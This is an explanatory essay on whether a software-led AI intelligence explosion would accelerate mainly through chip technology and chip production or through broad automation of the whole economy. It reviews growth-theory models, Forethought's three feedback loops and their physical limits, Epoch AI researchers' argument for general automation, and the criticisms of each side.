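# Would AI-driven growth act mainly on chips or enlarge the whole economy during a software-led intelligence explosion?

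## What the dispute is about, and the growth theory it uses

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI systems, and progress speeds up as a result. It depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which then produces better AI. Forecasters often expect this loop to close first in software, meaning the training algorithms, data and other methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of hardware. A software-led intelligence explosion occurs if the software loop is strong enough by itself to accelerate AI progress with little or no growth in the stock of chips.

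The owners of such systems would have a very large supply of AI labour, and forecasters disagree about where it would have the most effect. Some expect the acceleration to continue mainly through chips. AI could improve chip technology (the research and design that make each chip better) and, with robots, expand chip production (the manufacture of chips, including the factories, or "fabs", and their equipment, materials and energy). Others expect AI labour to spread across the whole economy, with chips growing as one part of a much larger total. A third group thinks that scarce inputs that AI cannot quickly increase would limit both.

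The question came up in roughly this form in a 2025 exchange about the full-stack intelligence explosion, in which software, chip technology and chip production all feed the acceleration. One participant suggested that such an explosion might look more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy than like targeted automation of chip-making, since at least the energy supply would have to grow too. The same participant still expected focused automation of chip production to provide most of the acceleration. The analysts who had proposed the full-stack scenario agreed on the substance. The two views are compatible because the first is about how much of the economy would grow, and the second is about what would cause most of the acceleration.

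### Where AI works, what keeps it accelerating, and where output rises

The question "Would AI act on chips or on the whole economy?" can mean at least three things. It can be about which industries the AI workers spend their time in, which feedback loop progress needs to keep accelerating rather than level off, or which industries' measured output rises in the national accounts.

AI labour could be deployed across the whole economy while the feedback loop that sustains the acceleration runs through chips. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does the work of a human knowledge worker and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. If companies rented out most of these chips as bookkeepers, paralegals and support staff, the AI labour would work in offices in every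 industry. But earning ten to a hundred times the running cost would also be a very strong reason to build chip factories. The article describes trillions of dollars flowing into chip production, with every new chip providing both another worker and more computing power for training the next model.

Even with the same chips and AI systems, measured output also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If firms buy about as much bookkeeping as before and pay less for it, the measured output of bookkeeping barely changes, and the boom shows up in semiconductors, construction and electricity. If cheap bookkeeping leads firms to buy ten times as much of it, business services grow as well.

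The disagreement over "chips or the economy" may therefore be small. The participants mostly disagree about the feedback loop, which they analyze with tools from growth economics.

### When growth speeds up

Let *S* stand for the level of AI software. A convenient measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability: halve the compute needed and *S* doubles. Suppose that a research team of fixed size works on improving it. With units chosen so that the constants drop out, a standard equation for its progress is

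growth of *S* per unit of time = *S*^(1 − β)

The exponent on *S*, 1 − β, combines two effects. The 1 reflects how existing knowledge helps researchers find more, and β measures how *S* affects the difficulty of the next improvement. A positive β means that good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *S*^(−β). Other things equal, the growth rate therefore falls as *S* rises if β is positive and increases if β is negative.

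- **β above 0.** The percentage growth rate falls as *S* rises. With β = 1, the software gains the same absolute amount every year, which is straight-line growth. With β = ½ it grows as the square of time, faster than a line and slower than any exponential.
- **β equal to 0.** The percentage growth rate stays constant, and *S* grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest.
- **β below 0.** The growth rate rises with the level. Take β = −1 and start from *S* = 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next takes a quarter and the next an eighth, so that *S* passes every finite number before one full unit has gone by.

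Growth whose rate keeps rising until the model reaches infinity in finite time is called explosive or hyperbolic growth. Economists who use such models expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail as the economy nears some limit. The term "explosive growth" is also used more loosely. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as an increase in gross world product of more than 30% a year. An economy growing at a steady 45% a year would meet that definition but not the stricter one.

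With a fixed research team, growth is not explosive as long as β is positive, and growth theorists in this tradition take it to be positive. With AI, the research team is no longer fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of these loops, sets out the step that recent models rely on. Total AI labour equals the compute available for research multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so better software means more researchers on the same chips. Putting that labour into the equation changes the exponent on *S* to 1 + λ − β. Here λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Twice as many researchers working at the same time usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. Growth is explosive whenever λ is larger than β. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the research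 workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

Most of the literature states this condition in terms of returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when the cumulative research input to it doubles. With no crowding (λ = 1), the equation implies that *S*^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that total doubles *S*^β, which doubles *S* 1/β times, so *r* is 1/β. If there is crowding and research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is λ/β. Requiring λ to exceed β is therefore the same as requiring *r* to exceed 1.

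Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note, illustrates the threshold at 1 with a hypothetical system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output as new input. That adds 2 units to a base of 200, which is growth of 1%. Later the inputs have doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and still grows at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests 8 units and grows at 2%. At 800 units of input and 320 of output, it grows at 4%. A larger base needs more new input to grow at the same rate, so growth accelerates only if output grows proportionally faster than input.

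Human population growth accelerated for a long stretch of history. In Forethought's table, a world population of about 200 million at the start of the Common Era took 1,100 years to double. The next doubling took 660 years, and the one that began in 1760, from 800 million, took 140. The rise from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took 40 years. More people grew more food, and they also thought of better ways to grow it. Forethought cautions in the same note that no system can keep accelerating indefinitely, because returns fall below 1 as it approaches physical limits, so a period of acceleration is always the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

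But *r* does not measure how long one trip around the loop takes. The equation above treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in steps that each take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the duration of one step the generation time and proves that a model with such steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The paper illustrates this with an old toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Since they run on those computers, they manage the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, so the whole infinite series fits into four years. If the generation time has any minimum above zero, growth can no longer reach infinity in finite time. It can still be faster than exponential, and the difference might not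 be noticeable in the economy while it is happening. The result therefore corrects what the standard models imply about the end of the process more than it refutes them. It matters more for a loop that has to wait for a new factory than for one that only has to wait for a training run.

### Why machine workers change the economy's own loop

The loop described so far works through knowledge. A second kind, which works through money, matters a lot to anyone who expects the whole economy to grow.

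Elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. A common textbook value for machines and buildings is about one third, so doubling them all while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%. Savings from that extra output buy more machines, but each adds less than the last, and growth from this source gradually stops. Doubling the workforce as well would double output, but today's economy can't turn extra output into more workers on demand, as it can with machines, and in practice prosperity has brought smaller families.

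Davidson points out that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate over the last 10,000 years, when growth in world output sped up a great deal. In the richest countries, by contrast, income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. The demographic transition, the shift to low birth rates as incomes rise, helps explain why the earlier acceleration stopped, because more output no longer led to more people.

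Machines that can do the work of people would restore the link. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe full automation of production as the case in which machines can replicate themselves. Output is invested in chips and robots, which do the work of people and so produce more output. Doubling the machines doubles both the labour force and the capital stock, so output doubles too. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in technology along the way makes growth accelerate. This is an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more machines or more research, which raise output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine it with the loop through knowledge and find that growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh diminishing returns.

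The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998). He assumed that machine workers could fill any human job and that their numbers would grow as fast as demand for them. His other assumptions were modest: human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. Before machines can replace people, output in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs are kept for humans alone, growth is slower, and output doubles every 27 months in his example.

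In Hanson's model, the elasticity of output with respect to computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27 when computers take over labour's part in production. The falling price of computers then accounts for about nine tenths of the new growth rate, even though AI labour works, and output rises, throughout the economy. The model cannot show what makes computers cheaper, because Hanson took the price decline as given.

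The 45% rate is also steady, so growth does not accelerate once the change is complete. Hanson got acceleration only in a variant where technology improves with production experience, and there small changes in the assumptions greatly alter the results. Lowering the elasticity for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate, and output accelerates without end. Exact figures from a model this sensitive are not a sound basis for conclusions.

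### Left shoes and right shoes

All of this assumes that more AI labour, or more chips, can go on raising output while other inputs lag behind. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.)

In the standard example, a shoemaker with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes has 100 pairs to sell. Another 900 left shoes add no pairs, so the elasticity of substitution between left and right shoes is zero. Black and blue pens are nearly perfect substitutes for someone who only wants to write things down, so the elasticity between them is very high.

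Most inputs fall somewhere in between, and the usual formula for such cases is

output = (½*X*^ρ + ½*Z*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *X* and *Z* are the two inputs and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Begin with one unit of each, which gives one unit of output. Then multiply *X*, say AI labour, by a hundred and leave *Z* alone.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after *X* rises a hundredfold |
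|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30.25 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, output keeps growing for as long as *X* does. Below 1, output has a ceiling because the scarce input becomes a bottleneck, or "weak link" as some economists call it. At 0.5, for example, even an infinite quantity of AI labour could at most double output. That ceiling is twice the quantity of *Z*, so it rises when *Z* rises. An elasticity below 1 therefore does not rule out fast growth by itself, and people who agree on the elasticity can still disagree about how quickly the scarce input could grow.

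Economists can apply the same formula at several levels, which causes some confusion. *X* and *Z* might be AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments, or chips and the electricity to run them, or everything AI can produce and everything it cannot. The elasticity may differ between these pairs, so an estimate for one is weak evidence about another.

### Older versions of the argument

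The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than the growth models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. Hanson's economy of machine workers is a different idea. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, separated the two because economic growth could speed up, even to doubling times of months, without any machine being smarter than a human or inventing a smarter successor. He sorted opinions by the return they assume on reinvested intelligence, which he compared to neutrons multiplying in a nuclear pile. If the return is slightly above break-even, the world economy's contributions dominate AI progress for some time,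 a view he attributed to Hanson (without Hanson's confirmation). If it is far above break-even, a single system pulls ahead by itself. The speed of the loop matters as much as its strength. Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor multiplied its neutrons by 1.0006 per generation and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrived late. With the same factor and no late arrivals, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's fast case was an AI that could rewrite its own software or get more servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

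## The case that chips are the main channel

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the most developed version of the argument for chips in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They expect software to come first, but argue that hardware could keep AI progress accelerating after software improvements run out, and could start the acceleration even if software improvements alone are too weak to do so.

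They describe three feedback loops, one each for software, chip technology and chip production. In the first, AI does the research and engineering work of AI companies. In the second, it does the research of semiconductor companies such as the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the third, robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running chip factories. Both hardware loops feed back into AI by adding computing power, which allows more and better AI systems to do the next round of work on chips.

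### Order and delays

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first because the work is entirely virtual, and because AI companies know their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves. Chip research should take longer because the tasks are more varied, much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI, and researchers often need a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production should come last because it needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

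Each loop also involves a delay. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it makes little difference until factories have made enough of the new chips to rival the existing stock. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how long that would take from NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. The delay is shorter if developers put a larger share of the new chips into frontier training runs. The longest delay is for new fabs, which take years to build.

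A wait of months is more plausible for chip design than for the rest of chip technology. Someone has to build ASML's improved machines and install them in a fab, often a newly built one, before they can print anything. A critic made this point in the 2025 exchange, and the authors agreed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, treats hardware improvements in general as depending on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

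AI might make chip design much faster. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026), an opinion paper, predicts that autonomous AI will design chips tens to hundreds of times faster than a process with humans in the loop. But Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that faster design does not speed up chip delivery equally. The software vendor Synopsys has reported speeding up one stage, writing and validating the code that describes a circuit, by up to 50 times, but Wang points out that such figures cover only selected steps. In a 2024 vendor-sponsored industry survey, only 14% of chip projects reported that their first manufactured chip succeeded, and 75% ran late. If AI agents produce candidate designs faster than engineers and testing tools can check them, the number of accepted changes could fall.

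On this account, an organisation trying to speed up AI would work through the loops from the shortest delay to the longest. It would start with quick software gains such as better fine-tuning. As those ran out, it would move to chip designs that existing factories can make, and then to the slower parts of hardware. It would also try to shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build fabs. The earlier loops would keep running, because new chips allow further gains from software adapted to them.

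Davidson and colleagues therefore think three kinds of explosion are plausible: software-led, "AI-technology" (which needs both software and chip technology), and full-stack. In their rapid scenario, a software-led explosion lasting some months produces technology that cuts the hardware delays, and the chip loops start before anyone notices software slowing down. In their two slower scenarios, AI becomes far more capable than humans only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

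### How much room each loop has

An accelerating feedback loop will not get far if it starts near its ceiling. Davidson and colleagues measure the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Their estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Main delay | Room before physical limits | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
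|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a model | About 13 orders of magnitude | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months, to print a new stock of chips | About 6 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build fabs | About 5, plus 9 with solar energy collected in space | About 80% |

The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about three orders of magnitude. If that relationship holds, software has room for about four more such steps, chip technology for two, and chip production for two to five.

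Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives the calculation. Its software estimate starts from human learning, which takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime. It assumes that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10^29 operations to train. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, machine training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Training could also become more efficient than human learning, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The estimate for these possible gains is another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12. Gains other than training efficiency would raise the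 figure somewhat, and the main paper uses 13.

One reader in the 2025 exchange found 13 orders of magnitude implausible. The reader argued that children spend much of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of that, so better schooling would not reduce total learning by much. The authors conceded that 13 sounds like a lot, but said the possible improvements on the brain they had listed easily came to more than eight. No experiment tests this part of the estimate, and its low and high ends differ by a factor of a million. But if software has less room to improve than Davidson and colleagues think, a software-led explosion ends sooner, and further progress depends on hardware earlier.

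Progress in chip technology is measured here in operations per joule. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the ceiling for the current type of chip at roughly two hundred times today's efficiency, or about two orders of magnitude. The rest of the six orders of magnitude would have to come from another kind of chip. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so the gap is six and a half orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

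A critic objected that energy is the wrong measure, because the cost of chips currently limits AI developers more than the supply of power does. A process that halved the cost of making a chip would let a developer buy twice as many without changing operations per joule. The critic guessed that cheaper manufacturing could add a few orders of magnitude, though it is unclear whether to count them under chip technology or chip production. The authors agreed. They had chosen energy because it gives a clear upper limit, and they still believe the total for the two hardware loops is right. Energy seems a reasonable measure for the ultimate limit, but it is less helpful for the first years of an explosion, when the price of chips would affect how many get built more than Landauer's limit would.

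The estimate for chip production is based entirely on energy. In early 2025 AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture by a factor of about 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude, and capturing all of the sun's output would add nine more. Only the first hundredfold comes from diverting existing electricity to chips, and the rest requires a larger energy supply. There may also be less electricity left to divert, since 80,000 Hours estimates that AI data centres already use about 1% of the world's supply.

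Besides how far progress could go, Davidson and colleagues ask how fast it could become. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year when they wrote. If it doubled every day, progress would be about a hundred times faster, which they consider conceivable. Their evidence for chip production is that two fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, so a biological system can double its stock of brains in roughly a day. They admit that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this kind of analogy weak evidence, because it invites endless argument over which comparison is right. Epoch AI would rather people picked a specific technology and estimated how long AI workers of a stated ability would need to build it. It could think of only one public example, a design for a minimal solar power system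 that could double in size within weeks, and that is about energy rather than chips.

### The odds that each loop accelerates

The percentages in the table come from the companion piece on acceleration, where Forethought asks whether returns to research, *r*, exceed 1 in each loop once AI has taken over the work. For software, Forethought puts *r* at around 1, possibly slightly higher, so it gives roughly even odds. Newer estimates cited by Chan and colleagues are a little more favourable, between 1.2 and 1.9. For chip technology, the historical returns are well above 1. Forethought lowers its estimate because the easy ideas are running out and some experts think the current type of chip is near its limits, but it still expects *r* to be comfortably above 1.

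The reasoning about chip production is different because it depends on robots that can build more robots and fabs. When machines can replicate themselves, even slight improvements in their technology are enough to make growth accelerate. Scarcer raw materials slow growth, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

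When several loops run together, Forethought adds their values of *r*. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, so doublings in each of them add up. With an *r* of 0.6 in software and 0.6 in chip technology, neither loop accelerates alone, but the two together do because their total, 1.2, is above 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three loops.

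Those figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. A 50% chance and an independent 65% chance give an 82.5% chance that at least one succeeds, even before counting cases where neither loop passes 1 alone but their sum does. Forethought explains why the loops would tend to fail together. If extra computing power does not make AI more intelligent, both hardware loops weaken, and if extra intelligence does not help much with research, all three loops weaken. The percentages are the authors' judgments, which they call very rough, and the ranking of the loops is probably more reliable.

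### Reasons to aim AI labour at chips

Chips are the direct input to more AI labour. An AI system that improves chips adds to the AI workforce directly, whereas one that improves bookkeeping saves a company money that someone must then spend on chips before the workforce grows. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI companies have been increasing their computing power by three to four times a year while their revenue has grown by four to five times, so revenue has so far more than kept pace with the expansion. The extra chips account for only part of that revenue growth, because better software and wider adoption also contributed.

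The AI chip sector is also small, so it can grow quickly by drawing resources from the rest of the economy. If making and running AI chips took up 1% of the world's workers, machines and energy, moving another 1% across would double the sector. Doubling the whole economy would take as many additional workers, machines and power stations as the world already has. The sector's advantage shrinks as it grows. If AI's electricity use started at 1% of the world's present supply and doubled every year, it would exceed that supply within seven years.

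Companies and governments also have strategic reasons to build up chips. According to Davidson and colleagues, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms would have a faster software-led explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. This gives companies a reason to build up chips before the explosion starts, even at a loss. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might make threats or act preemptively.

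However, military motives could also lead governments to expand more than chip production. A speaker in the podcast conversation suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. A government that believed this would want to expand industry in general.

### Who would hold power

Davidson and colleagues think the type of explosion would affect who ends up in control. The owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software-led explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading developers. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, power could be concentrated in one country or even one company.

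In an AI-technology explosion, the same owners would need better chips to keep going. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry, which would give them and their governments indirect influence. A full-stack explosion would also need mining, construction and energy, so it would spread power most widely. Countries such as China and Saudi Arabia could play a large part because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues say authoritarian states might have an advantage over democracies here, partly because they could keep savings rates higher. In the podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility that such a state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

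If these claims are right, the leading AI companies and the countries with heavy industry have different interests. Companies that are ahead in software gain most if software alone is enough, while countries that are behind in software but strong in construction and energy have more reason to invest in the hardware loops.

### From a strong loop to a large share of the labour

Even if the chip loops accelerate, most AI labour need not work on chips. Returns to research are measured in doublings, so they don't depend on the share of labour that chip research gets, as long as that share is constant. If chip research always gets 5% of AI labour, its cumulative input doubles whenever the cumulative total doubles, just as it would with 50%. The smaller share makes the start slower but does not change *r*.

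Five per cent of AI labour could also be a very large workforce. In one illustration from 80,000 Hours, an intelligence explosion results in about 270 million AI workers after a year, compared with about 10 million human scientists today. Five per cent of those AI workers would be 13.5 million, so chip research could have more workers than all of today's science even if the other 95% of AI labour did something else.

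Chip-making might not be able to use many more AI workers. Extra designers can do little to speed up a fab's construction, and extra researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. The AI workers' owner might earn more by renting them out to other industries and investing the income in fabs. In that case, most of the new money would go to chips even though most of the AI labour would be used elsewhere.

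Building chips at such a rate is also worthwhile only if customers across the economy keep paying for AI workers. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots this demand would eventually run out. Once everyone had the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would then be the more profitable investment, so AI labour would move into robotics.

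The order of priorities that Davidson and colleagues describe applies to someone whose goal is faster AI progress. A developer in a race may have that goal for a while. A company that wants profit, or a government that wants medicines or weapons, would compare what an extra AI worker can do in each sector, and they couldn't learn that from the value of *r* or the distance to physical limits. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that chips could supply much of the acceleration than it is of where most AI workers would be.

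The chip production loop has the best odds, at 80%, but the argument for it is the least specific to chips. Forethought says the figure rests on the usual argument that economic growth will accelerate once machines can do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, apply that argument to physical industry in general. They argue that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year. Robots that can build any kind of factory can build chip fabs, but they can also build power stations, houses or more robots, and the argument gives no reason to expect one of these over another.

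## The case that the whole economy would grow

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most AI workers to do the kinds of ordinary jobs that most human workers do now, which have little to do with research or chips. They made this argument as researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, in its 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development).

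They agree that automating all research, and nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they doubt that research would be AI's most valuable use. In their view, the heads of the leading AI companies disagree. Three of the five benefits of AI that Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists in one essay are kinds of research, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks mainly about curing diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread through the whole economy, as the transistor did, but thinks its effect on science will probably matter most.

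### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is the growth record of the United States. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. Part of that came from capital deepening, or growth in capital per worker. Another 0.8 points a year came from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of TFP growth to research funded by private firms. Public research makes up only about a quarter of research spending, but its benefits spread more widely, and Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens to credit it with roughly another 0.2 points. On these estimates, research contributed about 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity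 growth.

Capital deepening accounts for about half of labour productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how between firms. The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, and capital contributes roughly five times as much to growth as private research does.

Labour matters more to output than research does. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, and Erdil and Barnett think the figure for research is about a fifth of that. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that if AI can do both kinds of work, most of the value is in the work that the economy now pays the most for. The resulting, much larger economy could reinvest its output in capital and improve its productivity through practice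 as well as research. They think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

The 20% figure is probably too low, because research causes some capital deepening. Suppose better technology raises TFP by 1%. Output rises by 1%, and if people save a constant share of their income, the capital stock eventually rises by 1% too. With labour's share of income at 0.6 and capital's at 0.4, the extra capital adds another 0.4% to output. That increase leads to still more capital, which adds 0.16%, and so on. In total, output rises by 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67%.

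By the same reasoning, the 0.4 points of TFP growth from research eventually raise labour productivity by about 0.67 points a year, which is 35% of 1.9. Research's share of growth is therefore no longer small, though it is still less than half. This calculation is not in the essay, and it relies on the standard growth model, in which capital grows in line with output in the long run.

Economists also disagree about how much of TFP growth comes from research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in effect credit research with all of it. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported, since TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research. They concede, though, that the paper's estimates imply an elasticity of output with respect to research spending of about 0.3, which is about the same as their figure for capital and half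 their figure for labour.

An elasticity relates percentage changes, and the research workforce is small, so a given number of AI workers would enlarge it by a much higher percentage than they would the ordinary workforce. In an economy with 100 ordinary workers and 5 researchers, adding 5 AI workers to ordinary jobs would enlarge that workforce by 5% and raise output by about 3%. Adding them to research instead would double the research effort, provided they also got the laboratories and equipment they need. With an elasticity of 0.3, that doubling would eventually raise output by 23%, and even Erdil and Barnett's lower elasticity gives about 9%.

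The result changes once AI workers far outnumber people. Long-run output is then highest when AI workers are divided in proportion to the two elasticities, which would put between two thirds and five sixths of them in ordinary jobs. These calculations are also only illustrations, and they leave out how long research takes to produce results. But they suggest that the essay's conclusion fits a world with plenty of AI labour better than the early years, when there is little of it.

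The owner of the first AI workers might still not use them for research. Erdil and Barnett stress that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. AI workers could therefore earn the owner more in ordinary jobs even when they would add more to growth as researchers. This is a good reason to expect wide deployment, but a weaker reason to think that wide deployment speeds up growth the most.

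### Which jobs AI could take over first

None of this would matter much in the early years if AI could do research long before it could do other work. Erdil and Barnett think AI is more likely to be able to do other work first. They took 14 tasks that medical scientists do, ranked by importance, from O*NET, a US survey of occupations. They judged whether an AI could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, in which they include writing, coding and mathematics. They concluded that it could do six of the 14, including only one of the five most important. The six included writing journal articles and grant applications, but not preparing tissue samples or handling toxic materials.

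Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need physical presence. The results suggested that a lot of research is either physical or requires managing a long project on a computer. An AI with all those abilities could already do many routine jobs, so they expect automation to reach much of the general workforce before it takes over research completely.

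This is fairly weak evidence. The labels are guesses about which abilities a task requires, and neither exercise tested an AI system on the tasks. Medical scientists are also a favourable example, because much of their work happens in a laboratory. Even some of the tasks that failed, such as planning studies, might need a capable computer agent rather than manual labour.

Research on AI itself is the obvious exception. Erdil and Barnett would consider a software-led intelligence explosion about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they expect that a shortage of computing power for experiments would end it early.

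Erdil and Barnett call their alternative a "general automation explosion". In their scenario, more computing infrastructure lets AI do a gradually wider range of tasks, companies adopt it in one industry after another, and growth eventually accelerates a lot. Before that happens, several waves of automation displace many workers over years or decades and change public opinion about AI. Even after AI can do all research, Erdil and Barnett expect it to speed up science mainly through other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. A dramatic acceleration in science and technology would count against their account if most offices and shops still employed about as many people as before.

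Erdil and Barnett also have a commercial interest in broad automation. With Tamay Besiroglu, another Epoch AI researcher, they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In their announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described the market as the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn, or about $60 trillion worldwide. Fortune reported that the announcement led some people on X to question Epoch AI's integrity. Mechanize sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training their models, and says it currently focuses on software engineering. Both sides could have predicted that choice, because software engineering is both an ordinary office job and a large part of AI research.

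### Replies to the essay

One critic largely accepted the account of economic growth but still expected targeted automation of AI research to matter most, with broad automation following from it. Davidson and colleagues had already argued that AI research is easy to automate because it is virtual and AI companies know it well. The critic added that the first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them to replace the highest-paid workers, such as AI researchers. Exceptional ability also seems to be worth more in research than in most jobs. Research tolerates mistakes, so a model that has many bad ideas and an occasional brilliant one could be very useful to a laboratory, though it would be unacceptable as a surgeon. Few laws require a human to do AI research.

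These points are relevant to the order in which tasks are automated, but they do not affect the growth accounting. They are more convincing for AI research than for medicine. Both the essay and the reply are consistent with a world in which AI companies automate their own research first and then earn most of their revenue from bookkeeping and customer service.

The same critic argued that economic value may not matter most to governments. Automating research on AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons could add more to a country's power than spreading the same amount of AI labour across its consumer industries. Another critic pointed out that output is a poor measure of benefit, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than the income it generated.

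Erdil and Barnett observe that researchers have long automated parts of their work, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, and that scientific progress has not exploded. One reply was that the coding tools had become really good only recently, and that most organisations had not yet adapted to them. If so, evidence from 2025 or earlier is a weak guide to what more capable tools would do.

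The most relevant reply to the essay is that it leaves out the chip-technology loop. Erdil and Barnett argue that software probably could not keep improving for long on a fixed stock of chips, but better chips would relieve the shortage their argument relies on. They do say that AI could speed up the supply of chips, but only if it were widely deployed along the semiconductor supply chain and probably beyond it. As the critic noted, that is close to a full-stack intelligence explosion. The disagreement is over the period before such an explosion, when AI might do chip research but robots could not yet build much.

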